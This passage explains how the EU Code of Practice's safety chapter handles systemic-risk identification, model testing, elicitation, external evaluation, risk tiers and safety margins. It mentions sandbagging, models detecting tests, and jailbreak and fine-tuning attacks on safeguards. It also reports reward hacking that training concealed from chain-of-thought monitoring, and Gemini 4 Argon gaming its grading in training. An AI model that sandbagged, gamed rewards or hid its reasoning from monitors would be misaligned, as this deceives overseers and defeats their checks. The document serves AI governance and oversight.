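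A signatory can't argue that one of these risks isn't systemic, though it may find that its own model poses very little of that risk. It also has some freedom to choose what to focus on within each risk. For example, METR's template sets a CBRN risk tier for chemical and biological weapons only. It leaves out radiological weapons because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because an AI model could not overcome the difficulty of getting nuclear material. A signatory that copied this would need to justify leaving those two out, since the chapter's definition names all four kinds.

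### The open process for other risks

The company first lists candidate risks of five types, which match the harms named in the Act's definition of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the chapter's examples, which include major accidents, privacy, discrimination, non-human welfare, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

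The company must also consider general research, incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel. The AI Office can therefore point out a risk the company has overlooked, but the company still decides whether that risk is systemic.

Next, the company analyses the nature of each candidate risk. The chapter lists three essential characteristics, which are the three parts of that definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it significantly affects the EU market, and it can spread at scale along the value chain.

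Six further characteristics contribute to the judgement:

| Contributing characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows as models become more capable, or may first appear in the most advanced ones |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows as the model reaches more people |
| High velocity | The harm can happen faster than anyone can respond |
| Compounding or cascading | The harm can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction |
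| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Undoing the harm would take extraordinary effort, money or time, if anyone could undo it at all |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm |

The chapter doesn't specify how many of the six contributing characteristics a risk needs or how to weigh them. The natural reading is that a risk must have all three essential characteristics to be systemic, and that the contributing ones help with borderline cases.

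The company also looks at where each risk might come from. The chapter lists 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning; 10 propensities, such as a tendency to make things up; and 13 affordances and circumstances, such as the number of users. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, some of these sources, such as the ability to learn new tasks and the tendency to collude with other AI systems, closely match the problems that AI agents raise.

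Finally, the company decides which candidate risks are systemic. If Appendix 1 is unclear, the company should interpret it in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is. It should also extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption, so it can't dismiss a risk just because no harm has happened yet.

The Model Report must describe this process, but the chapter does not explicitly require a reason for each candidate risk the company rejects. Under METR's template, the company also records which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one.

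### From a risk to a scenario and a risk model

"Cyber offence" is too broad to test for directly. Measure 2.2 therefore requires the company to develop scenarios for each risk, in appropriate number and detail. In one scenario, a criminal gang might use the model to break into small companies and demand ransoms. In another, a state's hackers might use it to cut off a region's electricity. These attacks require different abilities, so a company that wrote only the ransom scenario might never test whether its model can help attack a power grid.

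The choice of attacker also affects how hard the company has to test. Its testers must be at least as good at getting the most out of the model as the attackers in the scenario would be, so a company that considered only amateur attackers could meet this requirement with weaker tests.

Measure 3.3 then requires risk modelling, which the chapter defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. The company must build on its scenarios and take into account what it has learned from tests and other research. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that risk modelling should in turn inform how tests are designed, for instance by showing which step of an attack matters most.

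A risk model doesn't need numbers to meet this definition, because the company estimates probability and severity under a separate measure. But numbers without a pathway would not be enough. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly argues that in cybersecurity, a coherent scenario has to come before any robust estimate.

The method must also be at least "state of the art", which is a harder requirement. The chapter's glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice, but doesn't specify a method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

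Nuclear and aerospace engineers have mature methods for assessing risk because they can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail. Nobody can make a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, because it can do many things in open-ended settings. As a result, signatories have no method that they know the AI Office will accept, and it is hard for the AI Office to show that a serious attempt to identify and model risks falls short.

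### A worked risk model for ransomware

Some of the most detailed published models cover cyber offence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, each for a different kind of attack. Most of the lead researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats risk as harm arising from a sequence of events. To apply its method, modelers choose a scenario, break it into steps and estimate the yearly damage if attackers had no useful AI. They then ask experts how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty, and combine the answers in a simulation.

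One of the nine scenarios concerns ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers steal a company's data, encrypt its files, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private.

**The actor.** Each attacker is a group of about ten experienced criminals with around $1 million. To estimate the number of such groups, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, then narrowed the number with three more assumptions: 40% of the 200 attacked companies of this size, 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and 29% of those broke in through software flaws. That leaves about 9 groups, which they rounded to 10. They assumed that each group makes 200 attempts a year.

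The researchers took the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds.

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Find a vulnerable company and obtain the tools | 100% |
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Map the network | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
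| Collect valuable data | 90% |
| Keep remote control of the machines | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |

Multiplying these gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds.

**The harm.** A successful attack costs the victim an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay around $550,000. Recovery costs another $650,000. The expected damage from all ten groups is then:

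10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

This simplified calculation uses only the most likely value of each factor. The simulation draws from wide ranges of 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts per group, so there could be as few as 75 attacks a year or as many as 20,000.

In an invented example, if AI raised the chance of breaking in from 60% to 75%, and of running malicious code from 50% to 65%, the overall chance of success would rise to 10.4% and the damage to about $170 million. If AI also enabled twice as many groups to attempt these attacks, the damage would reach about $340 million, more than three times the original figure. None of these changes looks dramatic by itself, so a company that judged each test result separately could underestimate their combined effect.

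Murray and colleagues found that the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for amateur criminals who use phishing emails to redirect a company's payments. The estimates rose significantly further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the study's two hacking benchmarks. AI has improved considerably since October 2025, so the study's "current" estimates probably understate what attackers can now do.

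The numbers are much less reliable than the structure. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI, but only for this ransomware scenario. For the others, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. The researchers advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

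The models also assume that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods. Both assumptions could make the estimates too high, particularly for an AI with strong safeguards.

A signatory could still use this approach, because it shows exactly where people disagree. If the AI Office thought a company's estimate was too low, it could challenge a particular step, such as the 60% chance of breaking in, and ask for a test relevant to it.

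But this scenario alone would not be enough for a systemic risk assessment. An attack that costs one small company $815,000 falls far short of the "large-scale sophisticated" attacks in the chapter's definition, though AI might make attacks like this one far more common. A signatory would also need something like the researchers' scenario for a large American electricity company, in which state-backed hackers disconnect about 30 substations and around a million customers lose power.

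Average yearly damage is a poor measure for disasters of that kind because it can make a rare catastrophe look like a modest annual loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount.

Other methods rely less on past statistics. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts with a system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances. Assessors trace pathways forward from these to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could enable them. The framework produces a band of risk instead of a single probability. It may suit loss of control better, since there are no crime statistics for that risk.

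### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Some people rely so heavily on a chatbot for company and emotional support that they neglect other relationships or suffer when they can't use it. None of the four specified risks clearly covers this, so a signatory would have to identify it through the open process.

It belongs among the candidates. The chapter's examples include risks to public mental health, and signatories must report serious harm to a person's mental health as a serious incident. Several of the listed sources of risk also apply, including the ability to persuade, the number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment. A company with a popular chatbot would find it hard to justify ignoring the risk.

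It is much less clear whether the risk is systemic. For example, Company C and Company D might each have a chatbot with 50 million users in the EU and expect 0.2% of them, or 100,000 people, to become seriously dependent on it.

Company C decides that the risk is systemic. It considers an impact on 100,000 people significant. Other companies are building companion apps on its model, so the harm can spread along the value chain. Company C also believes that its model's better memory and more natural conversation make users more attached, which links the risk to advanced capabilities.

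Company D accepts the figure of 100,000 but estimates that a much weaker model would also have made 75,000 of those people dependent. It attributes only the other 25,000 cases to advanced capabilities and concludes that the risk isn't specific to those capabilities. It also blames the design of the apps, such as messages that urge people to come back, rather than the model.

Company D's point about app design is less convincing, because under the chapter companies should consider the software that will foreseeably surround a model. Its point about weaker models is more serious, because the chapter is unclear on whether a risk is "specific" to advanced capabilities only if weaker models could not cause it, or also if advanced models make it substantially worse.

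The specified risks give some support to Company C's reading. Criminals carried out cyberattacks long before they had AI, and the chapter's definition covers models that significantly lower the barriers to such attacks or increase their impact. By analogy, a model that made dependence much more common could pose a systemic risk even if some users would have become dependent on an older chatbot. But a rise from 75,000 to 100,000 may not be large enough.

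The contributing characteristics don't resolve the disagreement either. The risk grows with reach, and some of the harm is irreversible, such as a suicide. But dependence usually develops slowly, and the risk doesn't involve a few people causing disproportionate harm.

The two companies could also disagree about whether this is harmful manipulation, a risk that neither may leave out of its assessment. Deliberately training a model to exploit loneliness so that millions of people kept talking to it would probably count as strategic distortion of their behaviour. The definition would fit less well if dependence were an unintended result of making the model friendly.

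The companies could narrow the gap by comparing how often users become dependent on stronger and weaker models within the same app, which would directly test Company D's figure of 75,000.

### Which risks belong on the list?

During the negotiations over the Code, people disagreed about whether the term "systemic risk" should mainly cover extreme dangers or give equal weight to other risks, such as harm to fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the outcome as a compromise. Risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk in the open process, but the descriptions of the four specified risks hardly mention these rights, except under harmful manipulation.

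Critics object that a company can list discrimination as a candidate risk and then remove it by deciding that it isn't specific to advanced models. The company has a reason to do this, since each additional systemic risk means more tests, more modelling and another argument to defend. CSET cites a report that found that fewer than half of the AI companies it reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. This is a good reason to require companies to assess some risks, and to doubt that they will volunteer to assess the rest.

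Defenders of the list reply that the Code can't widen the Act's definition. Even a simple model can be biased when it screens job applications, so on a strict reading such discrimination is not a systemic risk, however serious it is. The Act covers recruitment tools separately, under its rules for high-risk AI systems.

This reply works for harms that small models cause just as easily, but not for every threat to fundamental rights. An advanced model might, for example, analyse millions of private messages well enough to identify a government's opponents. The chapter's list of risk sources includes capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", so its drafters evidently thought such risks could come from a model's capabilities.

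Defenders also argue that the evidence is stronger for the four specified risks. This is a fair point for cyber offence, where researchers can use crime statistics and hacking benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues limit their research agenda to cyber offence, CBRN and some aspects of loss of control, and leave out algorithmic bias and job losses.

The argument is weaker for harmful manipulation. METR's template proposes measurable risk tiers for the other three specified risks but leaves companies to define their own for manipulation. If providers must assess a risk that has no agreed measure, poor measurement isn't a sufficient reason to leave out fundamental rights. The chapter also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data.

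The Act does limit what the list can contain, as the defenders say, but the critics are right that companies face too weak a check when they apply those limits. The simplest remedy would be to require a written reason for every candidate risk a company rejects, as in METR's template. The AI Office can already get some of this information, because signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and share them on request.

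## How must a model be tested?

A signatory must test its model for every systemic risk on its list, and must try to bring out everything the model can do. It must also attack its own safeguards and, in most cases, have independent outsiders run tests before release. After release, it must give some outside researchers free access to the model. The rules, mainly in Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the chapter, set a standard for the tests but do not require any particular test.

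### Choosing the tests

A company starts by gathering "model-independent information", research and data not tied to one model. Measure 3.1 suggests sources such as scientific literature, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and surveys of people affected by AI models. The company must use this information to design its tests. For example, if incident records showed that criminals were using AI mainly to write phishing emails, a company that tested only whether its model could find software flaws would miss the most common criminal use.

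The tests must also cover the relevant "modalities", such as text, images and audio. If a model can hold a spoken conversation, a company that tests it only with written messages could miss a serious manipulation risk.

Samwald and colleagues list these methods as examples:

| Method | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer sets | Check the model's answers to fixed questions, for instance on virology |
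| Task-based evaluations | Give the model a job to complete, such as breaking into a test network |
| Benchmarks | Score the model on a standard set of problems, so that they can compare it with others |
| Red-teaming | Play the part of an attacker and try to make the model misbehave |
| Human uplift studies | Compare how well people do a task with and without the model |
| Model organisms | Deliberately create a model with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it |
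| Simulations | Place the model in an artificial version of a real situation |
| Proxy evaluations | Use unclassified problems that need similar skills when the real material is secret |

A company can choose among these methods or use others, but its testing must include an open-ended part, in which testers explore the model for unexpected behaviour. Fixed questions can only reveal problems their designers thought of.

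### The three parts of rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means results are as accurate as possible within the test itself. A company can support this by using enough test tasks, keeping the answers out of the training data, repeating tests under different conditions and reviewing what the model did.

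Testing a model on more tasks gives a more precise estimate of its success rate. The invented model Alder scored 30% on its hacking tasks at release, against a limit of 45%. If it solved 6 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%, so its true success rate on tasks of this kind could already be above the limit. If it solved 60 of 200, the interval is 24% to 37%, and the company can be much more confident that Alder is below the limit.

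External validity means that the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. To show this, a company might document how the test differs from real conditions and use a variety of test environments.

Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can achieve this without publishing its tests, either by having an independent team repeat them or by securely giving the AI Office the data, code and elicitation methods. This is useful when the test questions concern biological weapons.

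### From benchmark scores to real laboratories

External validity is probably the hardest of the three to establish, and two studies of biology novices show why. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based problems, some with AI models and some with only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The two groups did about equally well only on a virology test that required long answers.

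*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI makes novices more likely to succeed at real laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Participants attempted laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus from genetic material. Both groups had little relevant experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points on a 30-point scale.

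AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without). The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

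The two studies show that a company can't infer laboratory results directly from computer tests. Laboratory work takes manual skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong, and a written test measures neither very well. The studies used different tasks, so they don't precisely measure the gap between computer tests and laboratory work.

A signatory could not use the trial to dismiss a worrying benchmark score either. The trial tested AI models that are now well over a year old, and it did not include trained biologists, who might benefit more. The signatory would need some evidence that its own, newer model gives no more practical help than those did. Running a laboratory trial for every release would be slow and expensive, so a sensible compromise is to use benchmarks as an early warning and run trials only for models that score highly on them.

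### Getting the most out of the model

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. They may have written poor prompts, withheld useful tools or stopped the model too soon. The model may also have underperformed on purpose ("sandbagging"), and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation techniques that minimise under-elicitation and deception, for instance by giving the model more computing power, better tools or extra training.

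Besides matching the skill of the attackers in its risk scenarios, the company's elicitation must match how people are likely to use the model.

Likely use includes any product integration that the company is planning or considering. It also includes integrations that already exist for similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out that its own model will be used the same way. For example, if customers commonly connect a competitor's model to a web browser, the company should test its own model with a browser, even if it doesn't offer one.

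The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 10% of the time, a tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 41% with five attempts and 88% with twenty. Where an attacker loses almost nothing by failing, the 88% figure is the most relevant.

*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares eight developers' practices with this part of the chapter. The practices include flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in some CBRN tests, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

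### Testing the safeguards

Full elicitation shows what a model could do without safeguards. The company must then find out how well its safeguards work. Under Appendix 3.3, the more its case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including under attack.

The chapter mentions two kinds of attack. In jailbreaking, someone words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model a little more to remove its tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning attacks matter most for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't stop people from retraining their own copies.

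The company must consider whether each safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has already got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective. If Alder refused 99% of dangerous requests in plain language but only 60% after a known jailbreak, the company could not rely on the 99% figure.

### Staff, access and time

Testing teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk itself, so a team of programmers would not be enough for a biological weapons test. The chapter gives three indications of suitable expertise:

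- a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience;
- having designed a published test for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Teams also need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, its raw outputs before they become text, and the reasoning it writes before answering (its chain of thought). It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model. Without it, teams may be unable to tell whether the model can't answer a dangerous question or is refusing to.

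The company must supply relevant information, such as earlier test results, as well as enough computing power, staff and engineering support. The engineers' work includes finding software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

Testers must have time to design, run and analyse their tests properly. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days", or about four weeks, as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that allowed five days would need a good explanation. A new method could take longer than 20 business days.

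These details matter most for outside evaluators, who have often had to work with limited access, information and time. The chapter entitles them to the same "adequate" resources as internal teams. It doesn't specify what is adequate for a particular test, so a company and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether, for example, access to the model's internal activity is necessary.

### When must outsiders test the model?

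With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model. The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so a cybersecurity firm's tests for cyberattack risk would not meet it for biological weapons.

The first exception applies to a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer with regard to that risk. The second applies to a company that searches early and promptly notifies the evaluators it identifies but still can't appoint a qualified one. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a suitable search. A company that relies on the second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which should make release harder to justify.

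A company has to plan for this well ahead. If Alder's release date is 1 September 2027 and the evaluators need 20 business days, they must start by 4 August. If the company first holds a public call of the same length, it must open the call by 7 July. These dates leave no time to sign contracts or act on the results, so a realistic schedule would start in the spring.

An evaluator, which can be an organisation or one person, must have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security. It must agree to protect any confidential business information it needs to access. It must also be independent, with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and free to reach its own conclusions. The company may not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission.

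An evaluator's financial independence is difficult to define when the developer pays for the evaluation. A single fee doesn't necessarily make an evaluator dependent, but one that earns most of its income from a single developer could hardly afford to lose that client. The chapter doesn't specify what share of income would be too much.

The AI Office is trying to make these conditions more precise. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, participants gave positive feedback but also raised some concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence.

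The Commission describes the workshop report as the AI Office's current view, which may change as the field develops. A company can use the report as a guide when choosing evaluators, but following it does not guarantee that the AI Office will accept the choice. The AI Office can also evaluate models itself.

### Monitoring after release

No company can foresee everything people will do with a model, so Measure 3.5 requires monitoring for as long as the model is on the market. The results help the company decide whether the risk is still acceptable and whether to update its Model Report.

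The chapter lists eleven methods that the company must consider, though it need not use them all. They include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and watching public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse. A company that runs its own chatbot must monitor the model there. The developer of a downloadable model can't see most of its use, so forums and incident reports are more important.

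The company must also give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk;
- that version's chain of thought, if there is one;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are again exempt. The company must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, and it can set stricter ones for the version with the fewest safeguards, which would be the most useful to a criminal. It can give evaluators access online, on its own premises or in other ways. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate, so a company could try to satisfy the rule with very few.

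The company may use these evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train its models on their tests without permission. Such training could make the tests useless, because the model might learn the answers.

The company also may not retaliate against evaluators, whether by legal means such as suing them or technical means such as closing their accounts. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, create a significant danger to the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

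Under that procedure, the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. Longer delays are allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The chapter does not make clear who decides whether a case is exceptional. If a researcher found a way around Alder's biological safeguards, it might be reasonable to keep the method secret for longer, but that would be a poor reason to hide that the safeguards had failed.

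Read literally, the ban on retaliation covers only the independent external evaluators the company gives access to. A researcher who finds a flaw through an ordinary customer account can't rely on its protection.

### Gemini 4 Argon as a test case

Google, which has signed the Code, initially released its Gemini 4 Argon model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). About two weeks later, Dragan and Popa described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The fullest public account of the testing is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long.

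The table compares the report's coverage with Appendix 3.

| Appendix 3 | Coverage in Google's report | What a public reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous tests | Assessments of all four specified risks | Whether another team would get the same results from the same version |
| Elicitation | A general section, and separate ones for cyber offence and manipulation | Whether a skilled attacker could get more out of the model |
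| Deception during tests | A section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance, within the CBRN assessment | Whether the model hid abilities that Google's methods missed |
| Safeguards under attack | Sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm | Whether the attacks were as strong as real ones would be |
| Staff, access and time | No separate section in the overview of testing | Whether every team had suitable experts, the least restricted version and enough time |
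| External evaluators | A general section, and separate ones for CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation | Whether the evaluators were financially independent |

The report follows the structure of Appendix 3 fairly closely, but that is little evidence of the quality of the tests. In the restricted release, for example, cybersecurity experts were likely to connect Argon to professional hacking tools, so under Appendix 3.2 Google should have tested it with similar ones. To judge whether it did, a reader would need to compare the test setup with the tools those experts actually used.

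The part of the report on safeguards against misuse has no section on manipulation. This need not be a breach, because the chapter requires thorough safeguard tests only where the case for release depends on the safeguards. If Google concluded that Argon's manipulation abilities were acceptable without safeguards, lighter testing could be enough.

The assessment of loss-of-control capabilities also lacks the separate section on external testing that the other three risks have. There is a general section on outside testers, so they may still have tested for this risk. But Appendix 3.5 applies to each risk, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask who tested this one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate". This is a looser standard than the chapter's, though a signatory can hardly deny that the chapter requires their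 involvement.

Loss of control depends on how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Testers often read a model's chain of thought to detect such behaviour. Under the glossary, this counts as support for internal validity if the written reasoning represents the model's inner workings.

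Google's own evidence shows how training can undermine that condition. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's analysis of a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training put pressure on the written reasoning. Signs of "reward hacking", or gaming the task to get a high score, rose by 26%, while words associated with it fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A tester who relied on the written reasoning would have thought that reward hacking was decreasing when it was actually increasing. Readers should therefore want to know how far each reassuring result on Argon depends on the chain of thought.

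Other companies' reports have left similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three reports from spring 2025 and found that all were less developed in their examples of test material and their details of elicitation conditions. Companies have sound reasons to keep some of this private, since biological test questions could help an attacker or leak into training data.

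The AI Office should be able to check much more than the public can. A signatory's Model Report must include all relevant test results, explain the elicitation and describe the resources that internal and external testers had. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more.

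## How does a provider decide whether the risk is acceptable?

The provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with the model only if it meets them. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, called risk tiers, and the provider must add a safety margin to allow for error and change. If the risk is too high, the provider must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the model again. The chapter does not set a single limit on risk for all providers.

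### Estimating probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Measure 3.4 therefore requires a signatory to estimate both for each systemic risk on its list, using its scenarios, test results, risk models and records of serious incidents. It can give the estimate in words, numbers or both. The table uses invented figures to show how a signatory might describe the risk of cyberattacks.

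| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | "Moderate", on a scale from "low" to "critical" |
| Matrix in words | Probability: unlikely. Impact: high |
| Matrix in numbers | 1–3% a year. Damage of €100 million to €500 million |
| Probability distribution | In a given year, a 94% chance of no serious damage, a 5% chance of about €50 million and a 1% chance of about €5 billion |

The distribution takes the most work to produce but gives the most information. It implies average damage of €52.5 million a year, of which €50 million comes from the 1% case. A company that reported only the most likely outcome, no serious damage, would leave out the risk of serious damage.

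Numbers are optional, so a signatory may call loss of control "unlikely" without giving a percentage. This is reasonable for a risk with no statistics behind it, where "0.3%" would suggest false precision. But one company may use "unlikely" to mean one in ten and another may use it to mean one in a thousand, and the AI Office can't compare their estimates unless each company defines its terms.

### Risk tiers

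Measure 4.1 covers the decision itself. For each systemic risk, the company normally has to define tiers, which are levels of capability that it takes to correspond to levels of risk. Companies can test what a model is able to do much more easily than they can measure the chance of a disaster. A company's tiers for cyber offence might look like this:

| Tier | The model's ability | Safeguards needed |
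|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solves under 50% of a set of cyber tasks | Usage rules and ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | Solves 50% or more | Filters that block help with attacks, and strong protection against theft |
| 3 | Completes a simulated attack on a power company, without human help, in at least one of ten attempts | Access for vetted organisations only |

A company can release a Tier 2 model if it can justify why the safeguards for that tier are enough, so reaching a tier does not by itself make the risk unacceptable.

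The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. If a model reached Tier 3 in this example, the company would have to define a Tier 4. Otherwise the model could keep improving without reaching another tier.

Each risk tier must include model capabilities, so "a 1% yearly chance of a major attack" would not be a valid tier on its own. A company can add other measures, such as propensities or risk estimates. For loss of control, it might combine a model's ability to disable monitoring with how often the model tries to do so.

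For a risk outside the four that the Code specifies, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a company that had listed emotional dependence on chatbots as a risk might set a maximum share of users who show signs of dependence in a survey. It must use tiers for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four.

The company must also judge the model's overall risk. Suppose it estimates a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of the four specified risks and would accept up to 3% for any one of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. The company could reasonably accept each risk individually but find the total too high. One risk can also increase another, since a model that is good at hacking would be harder to control if it tried to escape oversight.

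A low tier doesn't by itself make the risk acceptable, because the company must consider everything it learned when it identified and analysed the risks. If its model fell short of Tier 2 but criminals were already using a similar model in serious attacks, the company would have to explain why its own model was different.

### The safety margin

Test results are never exact and models change, so Samwald and colleagues require a margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

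- **The source of the risk:** the model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment:** testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
- **The safeguards:** someone may get around them or switch them off.

In the example above, Tier 2 begins at 50%. Suppose the model solves 38% of the tasks. The company adds 5 percentage points for statistical error and 8 for weak elicitation, because outside testers got 8 points more than its own staff out of an earlier model:

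38% + 5 + 8 = 51%

The company must treat the model as having reached Tier 2, although it scored 12 points below the line.

A larger test would shrink the first allowance. At 95% confidence, the allowance is about 5 points for 360 tasks. With 1,000 tasks it would be 3 points, and the total would be 49%, just below Tier 2. A company that wants to avoid the cost of Tier 2 safeguards therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

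The chapter does not specify how large a margin should be or how to combine its parts, and here the method of combining them determines the model's tier. Adding the full 8 points for poor elicitation is easier to defend, because poor elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable than it is. A company might instead combine the two errors as √(5² + 8²), or 9.4 points, arguing that independent errors rarely both reach their maximum. That gives 47.4% and keeps the model in Tier 1, but the argument is weak because it treats poor elicitation as a random error.

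Both allowances in this example concern the assessment. If the company expected users to connect the model to better hacking tools within six months, it should add another allowance for that.

Providers need a different calculation for uncertainty about safeguards. A filter that stops 98% of dangerous requests lets 2 in 100 through. If a new jailbreak cuts the filter's success rate to 90%, 10 in 100 get through, five times as many. A fairly small loss of effectiveness can therefore multiply the remaining risk, so a provider that relies on one very good filter needs a wide safety margin.

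A wide safety margin can cause filters to block harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the public safety report issued with the model, describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Anthropic kept it while trying to reduce the number of these mistaken blocks.

### What happens when the risk is too high

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Because this applies to development, a signatory might have to pause training.

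The provider must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. If a model scores 38% now and the provider expects it to score 55% after the next stage of training, the provider should have the Tier 2 safeguards ready before that stage.

The company must then keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards, identify and analyse the risks again, and decide again whether they are acceptable. Withdrawal is of limited use for a downloadable model, because the company can remove the files from its website but not from other people's computers.

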